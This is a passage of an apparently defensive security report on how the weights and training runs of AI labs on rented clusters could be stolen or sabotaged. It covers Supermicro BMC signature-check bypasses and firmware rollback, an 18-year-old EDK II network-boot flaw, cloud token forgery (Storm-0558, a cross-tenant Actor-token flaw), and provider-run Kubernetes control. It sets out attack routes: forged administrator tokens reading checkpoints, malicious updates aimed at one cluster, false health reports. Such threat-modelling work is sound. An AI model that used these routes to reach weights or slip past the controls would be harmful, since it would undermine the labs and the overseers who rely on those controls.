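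The firmware for an AI rack's accelerators, network cards, drives and switches often comes from different manufacturers with different keys. Operators can't always install just the fix they want. Eclypsium's podcast episode *BTS 80 Exploring BMC Vulnerabilities* describes vendors that bundle a few security fixes into a large update, which may change settings or break compatibility with other parts. Operators then have to test everything again before installing the update, which is a good reason to wait, but the flaws stay unpatched for longer.

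### How Supermicro's signature check went wrong

A firmware signature helps only if the server checks it against the code it is about to install. Supermicro needed three rounds of fixes to ensure this on some of its boards. *Have you patched?* (Ivanov, 2026) gives the account of Binarly, a firmware security company that found most of the flaws. Binarly sells a scanner for such problems, but it demonstrated its attacks on working firmware, and Supermicro confirmed them.

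A Supermicro BMC image consists of several regions, such as the bootloader and the kernel, and includes a table of the regions the signature covers. Before installing an image, the BMC hashes the regions listed in the table and checks the result against Supermicro's signature.

The check wrongly relied on the table before verifying it. An attacker could supply a different table that directed the check to an untouched copy of Supermicro's code while the BMC installed something else. The signature was still valid, so the attacker didn't need the private key.

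NVIDIA's security researchers found the original flaw, which became public in January 2025 as CVE-2024-10237. Supermicro responded by restricting where regions could be in the image and which of them the table could list as signed. Binarly found a way around those restrictions, as well as a similar flaw in other Supermicro products, which used a different kind of table and had no such restrictions. Both findings became public in September 2025.

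Supermicro's next fixes checked the position of the table, but not whether the signature covered the table the BMC was reading. On one board, the update also removed the restrictions that Supermicro had added after NVIDIA's discovery. Binarly bypassed the new checks on both types of product and notified Supermicro on October 16, 2025. Supermicro confirmed the findings eight days later and released patches in January 2026. On boards of the type NVIDIA had examined, the BMC now verifies that the signature covers the table it reads. Ivanov believes this blocks the whole class of attack.

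Binarly's *Supermicro BMC firmware update validation bypass* rates one of the later flaws at 7.2 out of 10. The score is below "critical" because the attacker needs administrator rights on the BMC or has to trick an administrator into installing the image. That requirement is only partly reassuring, because Moore found several ways to get into BMCs without a login. An intruder who got in once could keep access after a password change, as with the Supermicro flaw that CoreWeave's red team found.

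The attack also worked with the BMC's own root of trust turned on. A separate security chip would probably have detected the change if it had checked the hash of the whole image against an approved list, as some providers' designs do.

### Old versions with valid signatures

Before the January patches, an attacker could attack a board without altering an image. Binarly found that a board running the latest firmware, version 01.05.02, would accept the older version 01.03.47 because Supermicro's signature on it was still valid. The older version had no protection against a false table, so an attacker could reinstall it and use the flaw that the update had fixed.

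Rollback protection prevents a device from accepting older firmware with known flaws. In a common design, each image carries a security version number, and the device stores the lowest number it will accept in a hardware counter that can only increase. When the manufacturer fixes a serious flaw, it raises the number in the new image, and the device then refuses images with lower numbers.

The drawback is that once the minimum has gone up, operators can't go back to an older version, even for a legitimate reason such as the new one making servers crash. A careful operator will install the new version everywhere and watch it for a while before raising the minimum, which leaves the old version usable in the meantime. Google's method of withholding credentials from machines with retired firmware is less drastic, because Google can presumably reverse it.

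Supermicro's patched boards reject older images because those images happen to have regions at positions the new rules don't allow. Ivanov tried to downgrade the patched firmware and failed. But if Supermicro later fixes another flaw without changing the layout or adding a version check, the boards might still accept today's version, which would by then be unsafe.

Ivanov was also concerned that the new firmware uses the same public key as before, which means Supermicro hasn't replaced the private key that signed the vulnerable versions. With a new key, the boards could reject all the old images at once, wherever the images' regions were. His other concern was that on one of the two boards he examined, the new checks run in the BMC's ordinary operating system, while the earlier ones ran in an isolated environment. An intruder with full control of that operating system might be able to skip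 the new checks.

### An 18-year-old flaw in the shared code

Because Supermicro wrote the faulty check itself, the flaw affected only its own products, but a mistake in EDK II can end up in servers from most manufacturers. On October 22, 2026, TianoCore published an advisory on one such mistake, CVE-2026-97631, and rated its severity 9.5 out of 10. The faulty calculation dates from April 2008, according to The Hacker News' *Google and Anthropic AI Found an 18-Year-Old UEFI Flaw* (2026).

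Quarkslab's *PixieFail* describes a flaw in the code for network boot, in which a server loads its operating system from another machine instead of its own disk. Companies use network boot, usually through a method called PXE, to set up or reinstall many servers at once. Someone who can reach a server over the network while it starts this way can crash it without a password, and may also be able to run their own code before the operating system loads.

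In a lab, Google's researchers disabled the firmware's signature checks in memory, and the machine started an unsigned operating system even though Secure Boot was still on. An attacker with that much control could probably also submit false measurements for whatever started next, so attestation wouldn't necessarily reveal the attack.

The flaw is harder to exploit than its score suggests, because the attacker has to reach the server during a short window and, to run code, must also know which firmware build it has. In a data center with well-separated networks, only someone already inside the provider's installation network could attack. But servers in AI clusters fail daily, and if technicians reinstall them over the network, the window opens often. Even without running code, an attacker could use the crash for sabotage by keeping repaired servers from rejoining a training run.

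It is unclear how far this applies to the best-known clusters. AWS's Nitro cards can present a network disk to a server as if it were a local one, so Rainier's servers may never use the faulty code. *Critical UEFI Flaw Exposes Millions Of Servers To Hijacking Threat* (Harper, 2026) reports that Microsoft's own version of EDK II, Project Mu, also has the flaw, but that doesn't show that Fairwater's servers run Project Mu or start over the network.

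ThreatRoundup's *Google and Anthropic AI Both Found the 18-Year-Old UEFI Boot Bug* (2026) reported no known attacks using the flaw as of December 2, and CISA had not added the flaw to its list of exploited vulnerabilities. However, exploit code was reportedly available in three public repositories.

Google found the flaw in May 2026 with a review system built on its Gemini models. Anthropic found it independently in early September, using an unreleased model that worked from the source code alone and also wrote a fix. *Anthropic's AI Found an 18-Year-Old Critical Flaw Hiding in Server Firmware* (Faisal, 2026) reports that people had missed it even though maintainers had revised the code four times, auditors had reviewed it, and testing projects had bombarded it with malformed input.

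The same EDK II package contained nine flaws that became public in January 2024 under the name PixieFail. Much of the server industry was relying on the package, although it had had no designated maintainer since mid-2023. In February 2026, TianoCore ranked it first among the unmaintained packages that needed attention.

### How a fix reaches each server model

TianoCore merged the fix into EDK II on October 15, but the merge alone didn't protect any servers. Each manufacturer has to add the fix to its own version of the code, test it on each server model, then sign and publish the new firmware. AIAIAI.FYI's *Google and Anthropic AI models find 18-year-old EDK II flaw* (2026) notes that HPE's corrected versions are dated November 11 to 13, about four weeks after the merge. Anthropic's *Finding and fixing an 18-year-old vulnerability in server firmware* (2026) warns that the fix could take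 months to reach machines in use.

The delay can be longer when the server maker gets the code through a firmware company such as AMI. In a CERT/CC notice on a different flaw that also let attackers bypass Secure Boot, the manufacturer GIGABYTE said it planned to add AMI's patch to its own firmware and publish the result before July 14, 2026. CERT/CC had notified GIGABYTE 14 weeks earlier, on April 8.

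*CVE-2024-13745, EDK II* (Suhanov, 2026) describes problems with how EDK II measures a disk's partition table for the measured boot record. Suhanov reported them privately on December 25, 2024, and still knew of no fix in May 2026.

A provider that builds its own firmware can skip much of this queue. Google knew about the network-boot flaw five months before the public did and could in principle have fixed its own servers in that time. Anthropic could write a patch, but it would have had to rely on its providers to install it on rented servers.

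The best argument for letting a provider update its whole fleet through one system is that a single team can fix hundreds of thousands of servers, probably including the lab's, without waiting for each customer to act. The argument gets stronger as AI speeds up the search for flaws. One speaker on Eclypsium's podcast expects AI to find flaws faster than the industry can repair them. Moore produced 123 findings in one month, which suggests this prediction may be right.

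### Slowing down a bad update

The same system can spread a defective or malicious update just as quickly. A malicious BMC update, for example, would give the attacker a BMC's powers over every server that installed it.

The usual safeguard is a staged rollout, in which the provider updates a small group of servers, waits, and checks for trouble before updating a larger group. Suppose a faulty version permanently disables 1 server in 500. In a first stage of 100 servers, the chance that at least one fails is about 18%, so the provider would probably miss the fault. In a second stage of 1,000 servers, the chance is about 86%. By the end of that stage, the provider would have lost about two servers, compared with about 200 if it had updated 100,000 at once.

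When attackers are already using a flaw, a slow rollout leaves most of the fleet exposed, so a provider may shorten the rollout stages for urgent fixes. That leaves less time to catch a bad update, and an attacker who controlled the rollout system could take advantage of this by marking a malicious update as urgent.

Large training runs complicate the schedule further because labs avoid restarts during them. The provider may prefer to update servers when they leave the job for repair. A long run could then include servers on several firmware versions, which would give engineers another possible cause to rule out if the run slowed down.

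Staged rollouts protect much better against accidents than against attacks. Malicious code can behave normally during the test period and act later. Someone who could choose which servers receive an update might also send a signed, malicious version only to one lab's cluster, so the provider's test group would never run it. Reserving the servers for that lab doesn't prevent this and may make them easier to identify.

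Providers can make it harder to push out a malicious update by requiring one person to sign each update and another to release it, so that one stolen login isn't enough. A public log of every approved version would also help, because a version meant for one customer would either appear in the log or fail a check against it.

Outside reviewers can look for problems before the rollout starts. The Open Compute Project, an industry group that publishes shared designs for data center hardware, launched a review program called SAFE in 2023. A manufacturer hires a security company from an approved list to examine a product's firmware. The reviewer then signs a short report that lists the hash of the version it examined and any remaining flaws. A lab with access to its servers' measurements could compare them with that hash.

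Such a report covers only one version. Even a small update produces a new hash, so the manufacturer must either pay for another review or ship code that no outsider has examined, a difficult choice when the update is an urgent security fix. Reviewers also miss flaws, as the auditors of EDK II's network code did. A SAFE review should be better at catching crude backdoors and design errors like Supermicro's than at finding one wrong calculation in a large codebase.

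## How far does the provider's identity system reach into the cluster?

An attacker who can log in as the lab can read its checkpoints without altering any firmware, because the storage system releases them to any identity with read permission. On a rented cluster, that system usually relies on the provider's identity service to verify who is making each request.

### How a token works

When a program on a server needs a checkpoint, it first obtains a token, a short statement of who is making the request. The identity service signs the token with a private key. The program sends the token with its request, and the storage system uses the matching public key to confirm that the signature is genuine. It should also check that:

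- the key is allowed to sign tokens for this type of account
- the token belongs to the same identity tenant as the data
- the identity service issued the token for use with this storage system
- the token has not expired
- the identity it names has permission to read the file

The storage system can usually make these checks without contacting the identity service, which is fast and lets storage keep working if the identity service fails briefly. But a token signed with a stolen key looks the same as a genuine one. And if a service skips one of the other checks, one customer's token might give access to another customer's data.

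### Whose identities are they?

The lab's own administrators run its identity tenant. If they give a program too many permissions, that is the lab's mistake, and changing providers wouldn't fix it.

The provider runs the shared service that hosts this tenant, which for Microsoft is Entra ID (formerly Azure Active Directory). Microsoft writes the software and holds the signing keys, so a serious flaw could affect every tenant at once, and no customer could repair it.

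The provider's employees also have accounts, which they use for email, source code and the tools that run the cloud. An intruder who took over one of these accounts would start on the provider's side, where the lab's tenant settings don't apply. The provider may still require separate approval before staff can access a customer's systems.

### Identities for machines

On Azure, programs on a server with a managed identity request tokens from a local address, and Azure keeps the underlying credential. On AWS, the lab attaches a role (a named set of permissions) to the server, and AWS supplies temporary credentials that it replaces before they expire.

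Both methods leave fewer long-lived secrets for an intruder to find. They also give the control plane more power, because anyone who can attach the lab's role or managed identity to a machine can give that machine access to the weights.

The two providers differ in what a server sends with each request. Many Azure services accept bearer tokens, which work for anyone who holds them. The Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), a report by a US government panel, explains that AWS customers instead sign each request with a narrowly limited key. In simplified form, the calculation is:

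signing key = H(H(H(H(secret, date), Region), service), fixed text)

signature = H(signing key, request)

H is a keyed hash, so nobody can compute its output without the first input. Someone who intercepted a request could at most repeat the same action, and a stolen signing key would work only for one service in one Region, and only for a limited time.

However, AWS has to calculate the same hash to check the signature, so some part of AWS must hold the secret or a key derived from it. An attacker who controlled that part could sign requests as the customer. An intruder who copied the temporary credentials from one of the lab's servers could also sign new requests until the credentials expired.

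### The stolen key in Storm-0558

In May and June 2023, a hacking group linked to the Chinese government read email from 22 organizations and 503 related personal accounts. The group, which Microsoft calls Storm-0558, used a stolen Microsoft key to sign its own access tokens. It downloaded about 60,000 emails from the US State Department alone and got into the mailboxes of the commerce secretary and the US ambassador to China.

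Microsoft created the key in 2016 to sign tokens for consumer accounts and meant to retire it in March 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, Microsoft replaced its consumer keys by hand until 2021, when it stopped replacing them altogether after the manual process contributed to a major outage. It had no automatic alert for old keys that were still active.

The consumer key opened government mailboxes because Exchange Online, Microsoft's email service, wrongly accepted it for business accounts. At customers' request, Microsoft had begun to publish its consumer and business keys through a common service, but it had not adequately updated the software libraries that were supposed to tell them apart. The Board concluded that the stolen key and this flaw together gave the group access to essentially any Exchange Online account in the world.

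The State Department discovered the intrusion before Microsoft did. The department's security staff had written an alert for unusual access to mailboxes, using a log that Microsoft then sold only with a premium license. The Commerce Department didn't have that license, so it couldn't examine most of the activity that took place before Microsoft contacted it.

Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses about how the group got the key, but the question remains unresolved. In a September 2023 post, the company said the most likely source was a crash dump (a copy of a computer's memory saved after a failure), which the group could have reached through an engineer's account it had taken over in 2021. Microsoft later acknowledged that it had found no crash dump containing the key, but didn't correct the post until March 2024. When the Board finished its review, Microsoft also didn't know when the key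 was stolen or whether the group had taken other keys.

This uncertainty matters to anyone who relies on the same identity service. As the Board pointed out, a company that doesn't know how a key was lost can't be sure it has fixed the weakness that led to the loss.

### What has Microsoft changed since?

In September 2024 Microsoft announced that it had moved its consumer and Entra ID signing keys into hardware-protected storage and begun to replace them automatically. Microsoft's *Securing our future* (2025) adds that the company had moved the consumer signing service to confidential virtual machines. Microsoft reported that about 95% of the machines that sign Entra ID tokens had also moved by November 2025. *Attested, Transparent, Sovereign* (Russinovich, 2026) lists one Microsoft token-signing service, XKMS, as running entirely on confidential computing.

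These changes should make it much harder to copy a key out of a server's memory, which is what Microsoft's leading hypothesis involved. As with firmware signing, they help less against an intruder who can send requests to the signing service.

Microsoft has also addressed the flaw in the checks. It reported that by November 2025 a standard library validated more than 94% of the Entra ID tokens used within the company. The rest could still matter, because old or unusual services are the most likely to check tokens with their own code.

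The Board also recommended two measures that would limit the damage from a stolen key. One is to give each customer a separate signing key. Microsoft reports that it has divided up "many key types", but doesn't say whether any customer has its own key. The other is to record each token in a database when the identity service issues it, so that other services can reject tokens that aren't there. Google redesigned its identity system to do this as much as possible after Chinese hackers broke into it in 2009. Microsoft reports high coverage for "critical tokens" but gives no figure.

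Oracle instead has each customer sign its requests with its own private key. Oracle needs only the matching public key to check them. An intruder therefore couldn't forge a request just by reading Oracle's copy of the public key, but could still get in if they managed to replace it.

### A missing check across tenants

Dirk-jan Mollema's *One Token to rule them all* describes a flaw he found in Entra ID in 2025. An old Microsoft service accepted a genuine token from his own test tenant as valid for other tenants, so, unlike Storm-0558, he did not need a stolen key.

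The token was an "Actor token", a type that Microsoft's services use internally. Exchange, for example, can use one to act on behalf of a customer's user when it contacts another Microsoft service. Each token lasted 24 hours, and nobody could revoke it. Entra ID kept no log of issuing them, and they bypassed customers' login restrictions.

The second fault was in Azure AD Graph, an older interface for managing directories. It failed to check that the token came from the same tenant as the user it was supposed to represent. Mollema could therefore have impersonated an administrator in almost any Entra ID tenant. He tested this only on tenants he was authorized to use.

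An attacker could have read a lab's directory without leaving any record in the lab's tenant. Changes would usually have created a log entry, but under a legitimate administrator's name. The attacker could also have gained access to the lab's Azure resources, because the most powerful Entra ID administrators can give themselves rights over them.

Mollema reported the flaw, CVE-2025-55241, on July 14, 2025. Microsoft deployed a fix worldwide three days later and added further restrictions on August 6. It published a notice on September 4, and Mollema published his account on September 17. Microsoft found no sign of abuse in its internal records, but it's unclear how long the flaw had existed or how far back those records went.

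Microsoft said in its notice that customers didn't need to do anything. SecurityWeek argued that such wording hides how serious the threat was. A customer who read only the notice would have had little reason to check its logs for unexplained administrators.

Access to a shared identity service could give an attacker enormous power without always requiring a state's resources. Storm-0558 had the resources of a state-backed group, but Mollema was one researcher with a test tenant. Although his expertise is rare, the effort was closer to RAND's OC2, one capable person working for several weeks, than to a state operation.

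### Entry through the provider's corporate side

On January 12, 2024, Microsoft detected an intrusion by Midnight Blizzard, a group that the US government attributes to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft disclosed it a week later. According to iTnews' *Russian threat group crafted malicious OAuth apps to breach Microsoft*, the intruders tried common passwords on an old test tenant that didn't require a second login step. They used neither a stolen signing key nor a flaw in the token checks.

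The tenant contained a forgotten test application with elevated access to Microsoft's corporate systems. The intruders created new applications and used the test application to give them access to employees' mailboxes, according to Microsoft's *Midnight Blizzard guidance for responders on nation state attack* (2024). In March 2024 Microsoft reported that the group had also accessed some of the company's source code and internal systems.

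The identity service worked as designed, but Microsoft had given its own application the wrong permissions. A lab could not have seen or corrected that mistake. The published accounts describe access to Microsoft's corporate systems, not to customers' clusters, so they don't establish that the group could have reached OpenAI's servers. But a provider's email and source code could well help an intruder plan an attack on them.

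Microsoft has since removed many forgotten applications and tenants. Its *Securing our future* (2026) counts 1.4 million unused applications removed. It also reports that Microsoft has isolated 98.7% of credentials that could otherwise let someone move between environments, up from about 94% in April 2025. An intruder would need only one of the remaining credentials, though finding a useful one should now be harder. Microsoft also requires employees to use locked-down devices for all access to production systems.

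### Identity flaws in 2026

In August 2026 Microsoft disclosed a flaw in Entra ID with the maximum severity score of 10. An attacker without a login could have used it to run code in the service. A Microsoft engineer found the flaw, and Microsoft fixed it before disclosing it. Markovic (2026), in *Critical Microsoft Entra ID vulnerability exploited in the wild (CVE-2026-69836)*, reported that attackers had exploited the flaw, but social media posts collected in Intruder's *CVE-2026-69836* (2026) disagree about whether they had. It is also unclear which part of Entra ID the attacker's code would have run in, and so whether it could have requested tokens or changed permissions.

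Attackers did use a different flaw that Microsoft fixed on November 19. *Entra Connect Health flaw exploited to read tenant metadata* (Reyes, 2026) reported that the flaw was in Entra Connect Health, a monitoring service, and let attackers read information about customers' tenants. That information included administrators' email addresses, according to *Microsoft admits hackers accessed customers' private data* (Okunytė, 2026). An email address alone can't open a checkpoint, but attackers can use a list of administrators to choose whom to target with fake login pages.

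All these cases involve Microsoft, but that is weak evidence that AWS and Google have fewer flaws, because the Board noted that providers often don't publish flaws they can fix without customers' help. Microsoft now publishes the serious ones, and issued 53 such notices between January and November 2025. The Board also found that in 2023 the other providers had protections against stolen keys that Microsoft lacked, which is better evidence in their favor.

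### Which parts of a cluster would accept a forged token?

The intruders in Storm-0558 and Midnight Blizzard mainly sought email, and neither the Board nor Mollema mentions stolen model weights. Whether similar access would expose weights depends on which of the cluster's systems trust the provider's identity service. The table shows how such systems normally work, but Anthropic and OpenAI have not published their settings.

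| System | Identities it normally accepts | What someone posing as the lab's administrator could do |
|---|---|---|
| Provider's storage, such as Azure Blob Storage or Amazon S3 | Those in the provider's identity service | Read or delete checkpoints |
| Provider's web console and control plane | Those in the provider's identity service | Delete or replace servers, change network rules, grant more permissions |
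| Kubernetes run by the provider | Usually those in the provider's identity service | Start a job that reads the weights |
| Slurm or Kubernetes installed by the lab | The lab's own, unless the lab links them to the provider's service | Little directly |
| BMCs, switches and fabric managers | Device accounts and the provider's staff identities | Little directly |

The provider's identity system reaches the cluster most directly through storage, at least on Fairwater, where Microsoft says it uses Azure Blob Storage. An attacker can't read accelerator memory with a forged token, but one who could read a recent checkpoint would get a recent copy of the model's weights from it.

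The flaw Mollema describes fits this route best. An attacker impersonating an administrator could gain rights over Azure resources, and those rights could include permission to read the lab's storage. It is less certain that the key used in Storm-0558 would have worked. The Board found that the key could have opened other Microsoft applications that failed to check tokens properly, but it didn't establish whether Azure's storage was one of them.

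An attacker would need less access to stop a training run than to steal the weights. By impersonating an administrator, the attacker could delete servers or remove the managed identities that the servers use to fetch data. The lab would notice quickly, and would probably recover if it had checkpoints that the attacker couldn't delete.

### Controls that would stop it

The lab can set its storage to refuse any request from outside a private network, even one with a valid token. That would block someone who had a forged token but no access to the network. Microsoft offers customers this kind of boundary, and by November 2025 had enforced it on about 500,000 of its own resources. But an administrator can usually change the boundary through the control plane, so someone with a forged administrator's token might remove it first.

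Russinovich's slides describe a stronger version, which he calls a "virtual data diode". The server's attestation would include its network rules, which are meant to keep data from leaving even if an attacker takes over the service that handles it. A lab could then give its keys only to servers with the right rules.

Encryption keeps an attacker from reading copied checkpoints if the lab holds the keys somewhere that doesn't accept the provider's tokens. But if the lab keeps the keys in the provider's own key service, the forged identity that gives access to the storage may also give access to them. The lab can reduce this risk by releasing a key only to a server that also passes attestation, so that a token alone is not enough.

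The lab could issue its own credentials for the cluster's job system and refuse logins through the provider's service. A forged token then couldn't start jobs directly, but engineers would have another login to manage. The provider's control plane could still reinstall a server underneath the job system.

Good logs might help a lab cut a theft short, though they wouldn't prevent it. A lab knows which jobs should read its checkpoints and when, so unfamiliar access should stand out, much as it did at the State Department. The lab needs to collect those logs before an incident and keep them where someone impersonating an administrator can't delete them.

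The most thorough option is a separate identity service with its own signing keys. Microsoft runs separate versions of its cloud for some governments. Mollema thinks a token from the public cloud probably wouldn't have worked in those versions because they use different keys, though he couldn't test this. AWS GovCloud also has its own accounts and credentials. A provider could in principle do the same for one AI cluster. Microsoft's descriptions of Fairwater don't mention a separate identity service, and Fairwater probably uses the ordinary Entra ID.

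## What does provider-run orchestration see and control in a training run?

An intruder with a forged administrator login could also start a job that reads the weights, if the provider runs the cluster's orchestration software and accepts the same login there.

### How a job starts and recovers

Kubernetes keeps a record of every server, job and stored password in a central database, normally a program called etcd. Other programs use the database through an API server, which checks each request. A large training job typically goes through these steps:

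1. An engineer submits a description of the job. It names a container image, which is a package with the training program in it, and states how many servers the job needs.
2. The API server checks the engineer's permissions and writes the description to the database.
3. A scheduler chooses the servers. Training can't begin with half of them, so a good scheduler places the whole job at once.
4. On each server, a node agent (a small program that takes orders from the API server) downloads the container image and starts it.
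5. The training program obtains its storage credentials, loads the latest checkpoint and connects to the other servers.
6. Monitoring agents look for faults. When a server fails, the software removes it and brings in another, and the job resumes from a checkpoint.

Slurm works in a similar way, with a central controller and an agent on each server. In *System architecture*, Lockwood considers Kubernetes better suited to large training runs. Combined with Ray, a framework for running one program on many machines, it can restart a failed worker on a spare server without shutting down the rest of the job.

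A Kubernetes administrator can normally reach the weights using ordinary features, even though the database doesn't contain them. The role usually allows someone to open a command line inside a running container, or to start a new container with full access to a server's disks.

### Why training leans on this layer

Because one failed GPU can hold up a whole run, training depends on software that replaces it quickly. The best-known failure figures are now history. Meta's *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) reports 419 unexpected interruptions in 54 days on 16,384 GPUs:

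54 days × 24 hours ÷ 419 = about 3.1 hours between interruptions

If interruptions rise in proportion to the number of GPUs, a cluster ten times as large would be interrupted about every 19 minutes. Meta's engineers had to do significant manual work only three times in the 54 days, and software handled the rest.

A newer Meta paper, *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026), reports 2.3 interruptions a day per 1,000 servers for a job on about 32,000 GPUs. The Llama 3 rate was about 3.8, assuming eight GPUs per server, so the newer job had roughly 40% fewer interruptions per server.

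At 100,000 GPUs, however, they give a failure every 18 minutes, but scaling up the 32,000-GPU rate would predict one about every 50 minutes. The 18-minute figure may be rough, because they call it an estimate in one passage and production data in another. The larger cluster also spans several buildings, which might add failures that simple scaling misses.

The table adds figures from Google's *Gemini 2.5* (2025), *Google's Training Supercomputers from TPU v2 to Ironwood* (Jouppi, Lakshmanamurthy and colleagues, 2026) and *Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (2025). The companies may measure useful time differently.

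| Training run | Accelerators | Time between interruptions | Useful training time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta, Llama 3 | 16,384 GPUs | 3.1 hours | Over 90% |
| Meta, later job | About 32,000 GPUs | About 2.6 hours | 95–97% |
| Meta, largest scale | About 100,000 GPUs | 18 minutes | 44%, or 80% with a new recovery method |
| Google, Gemini 2.5 | Several pods of 8,960 TPUs | Several interruptions an hour | 93% |
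| ByteDance | 9,600 GPUs | Not given | 97% |

The 44% figure reflects slow recovery, since restarting the whole job at that scale took up to 10 of every 18 minutes. Part of that time went to returning all the job's GPUs to Meta's private cloud and requesting them again, which could take five minutes. Keeping a few spare GPUs on standby removed much of that delay. Meta's new method restarts only the group of GPUs that contains the fault while the others keep running. Similarly, during the Gemini 2.5 run, Google's system dropped the failed group and continued at about 97% of normal speed.

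For a lab that rents its servers, spares also determine how long it can manage without the provider's control plane. A failure every 18 minutes means 80 a day. If each one took a server out of service, a cluster of 12,500 servers with 1% held in reserve would run out of spares in about a day and a half. They would probably last longer, since many faults clear after a restart. But spares only help if the lab can add them to the job itself. If Kubernetes has to assign them and its API server is down, the job could stop at the next failure even though nearly every server is healthy.

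Training on much larger clusters may require splitting the run into several loosely connected learners. *Decoupled DiLoCo for Resilient Distributed Pre-training* (2026) models 2.4 million chips that each fail once a year, or about one failure every 13 seconds. Even a system that could drop failed chips made useful progress only 40% of the time, but splitting the run kept that share high. If each learner had its own orchestration system, the run might also survive an attack on one of those systems.

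### Who holds the database, the secrets and the administrator role?

Amazon's Elastic Kubernetes Service (EKS), Microsoft's Azure Kubernetes Service (AKS) and Google Kubernetes Engine (GKE) are the main managed versions of Kubernetes. In each, the provider runs the API server and the database, and the customer gets an administrator role for its own cluster.

Kubernetes can also store passwords and keys, which it calls secrets. Customers can generally encrypt these with a key they manage in the provider's key service. However, the API server, which the provider runs, has to decrypt a secret before delivering it to a job. The customer's key therefore protects much better against a stolen disk or database copy than against an intruder in the provider's control plane.

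SageMaker HyperPod, an AWS service for training models, adds automatic health monitoring and recovery and can run on EKS. Amazon's Nova model team uses the two together, according to AWS's *Amazon EKS enables ultra scale AI/ML workloads with support for 100K nodes*.

CoreWeave sells Slurm on Kubernetes (SUNK) for researchers who prefer Slurm's commands. Slurm's controller runs in containers on a Kubernetes cluster that CoreWeave manages. A lab that protected its Slurm accounts would still need to protect the Kubernetes administrator role, which is more powerful.

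A lab can also install Kubernetes or Slurm itself. The table shows the usual arrangement for each form, though a large lab may negotiate something different.

| Form | Master database | Secrets stored in the cluster | Administrator role |
|---|---|---|---|
| EKS, AKS or GKE | Provider runs it | Provider's API server can decrypt them | Lab holds it; provider runs the software that enforces it |
| SageMaker HyperPod on EKS | AWS runs it | Same as EKS | Lab holds it; HyperPod can also replace servers |
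| CoreWeave's Slurm on Kubernetes | CoreWeave runs the one for Kubernetes; Slurm's own records are in the lab's containers | CoreWeave's API server can decrypt those in Kubernetes | Lab holds both the Slurm and Kubernetes roles |
| Lab's own software on rented servers | Lab runs it | Lab holds them, on the provider's hardware | Lab holds it |

The lab could keep its database and secrets out of the provider's managed service by running the orchestration software itself, but they would still be on servers that the provider can reinstall.

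### Anthropic's clusters on EKS

On July 15, 2025, AWS announced that one EKS cluster could include up to 100,000 servers, with a maximum of 1.6 million Trainium chips or 800,000 NVIDIA GPUs (*Amazon EKS now supports up to 100,000 worker nodes per cluster*, 2025). AWS offers this size only to customers it selects (*EKS Scalability best practices*).

Anthropic is one of them. AWS describes Anthropic's EKS clusters as among the largest in use, with both Trainium2 servers and NVIDIA GPUs. Nova DasSarma, Anthropic's head of infrastructure, said in a December 2025 talk (transcribed by Kazuya) that EKS manages over 99% of the company's capacity on AWS. That capacity almost certainly includes Project Rainier. DasSarma also said that Anthropic reads data from S3 at 5,000 gigabytes per second.

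Anthropic wrote its own scheduler, Cartographer, which places a whole training job at once and accounts for where servers are on the network. The standard Kubernetes scheduler places most other work. Cartographer needs an up-to-date view of the cluster, which is partly why AWS changed how its API servers return long lists, according to Jeedigunta, Kulkarni and Tripathi in *Under the hood*. Anthropic decides where its jobs run, but AWS runs the system that records those decisions and passes them to the servers. An intruder in that system could change the records without breaking into Cartographer.

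AWS had to redesign etcd, the cluster's database, to support 100,000 servers. Ordinarily, several copies of etcd must agree on each change, which becomes too slow at that size. AWS moved that task to journal, an internal system it has been building for more than a decade. AWS also keeps the database in memory and stores the most heavily used kinds of record separately.

AWS puts each customer's API servers and etcd in a private network, which should help keep an intruder in one customer's control plane from reaching another's. Journal is much older than these clusters, so other AWS services probably depend on it too. The EKS team operates tens of millions of other clusters and probably uses at least some of the same tools for Anthropic's.

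Anthropic prefers a few huge clusters to many small ones. DasSarma explains that a single pool leaves fewer expensive chips idle, and that splitting one application across clusters would mean building another Kubernetes on top of them. AWS advises customers to divide ordinary applications into separate cells, but Jeedigunta and colleagues argue that training jobs need central coordination. The drawback of a single cluster is that one database and one administrator role cover more of the lab's work.

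AWS's tests suggest how fast someone with that role could act. Its software added 100,000 servers in 50 minutes, moved them all to a new machine image in about four hours, and removed them in 70 minutes. A machine image is the copy of the operating system and basic software from which a server starts. Kubernetes can limit how many servers change at once, but an administrator can usually raise the limit. An intruder might be able to change the software on a whole cluster in half a day, or remove all its servers in little more than an hour.

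### What OpenAI and Google have disclosed

OpenAI has described its orchestration in less detail. Two engineers from its fleet team spoke at a Google conference in 2026, and ZenML, which makes machine learning tools, summarized the talk. The team manages Kubernetes clusters for both serving and training. Google Cloud's listing for the talk, *How OpenAI builds Kubernetes GPU clusters*, covers OpenAI's use of Google's accelerators for serving models.

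OpenAI's job advertisement *Software Engineer, Fleet Infrastructure* says the fleet team builds its own scheduling and quota systems and automates how Kubernetes clusters are set up and upgraded. Another, *Software Engineer, Frontier Clusters Infrastructure*, asks for strong knowledge of Kubernetes internals and experience with bare-metal Linux. The advertisements suggest that OpenAI runs at least some of its Kubernetes control planes itself, but a team could also need those skills to manage clusters on AKS. The documents don't establish who holds the database at Fairwater.

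CNCF, the foundation that oversees Kubernetes, published a case study in which an OpenAI manager described an earlier cluster with servers in the company's own data center and the API servers and etcd in Azure. OpenAI still depended on a cloud provider for that cluster, even though it owned the building and the machines.

Google has built larger clusters than AWS has announced, at least in tests. *How Google Does It* (Massri and Różacki, 2025) reports a GKE cluster of 130,000 servers in an experimental mode, twice the supported limit of 65,000. To reach such sizes, Google replaced etcd with a store built on Spanner, its distributed database (BigDATAwire, 2024). Google also sells Spanner as a cloud service, so a customer's cluster records now depend on technology that many others use.

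### False health reports

In one AWS test, engineers deliberately degraded 1,000 servers, and the orchestration software replaced them all in under five minutes. An intruder who could forge health reports could make the software remove healthy servers repeatedly, and the lab might at first blame a bad batch of hardware.

Hiding a real fault could do more lasting damage. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from invalid numbers or silent data corruption to seven servers. Some investigations took several days. In one case, 32 neighboring parameters out of 2 trillion had jumped to enormous values. Someone who suppressed a faulty server's warnings could leave errors like this in a run for longer. The lab can catch some of these errors independently by testing its checkpoints, and by repeating the same calculation on different servers and comparing the results.

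### Provider software inside the lab's machines

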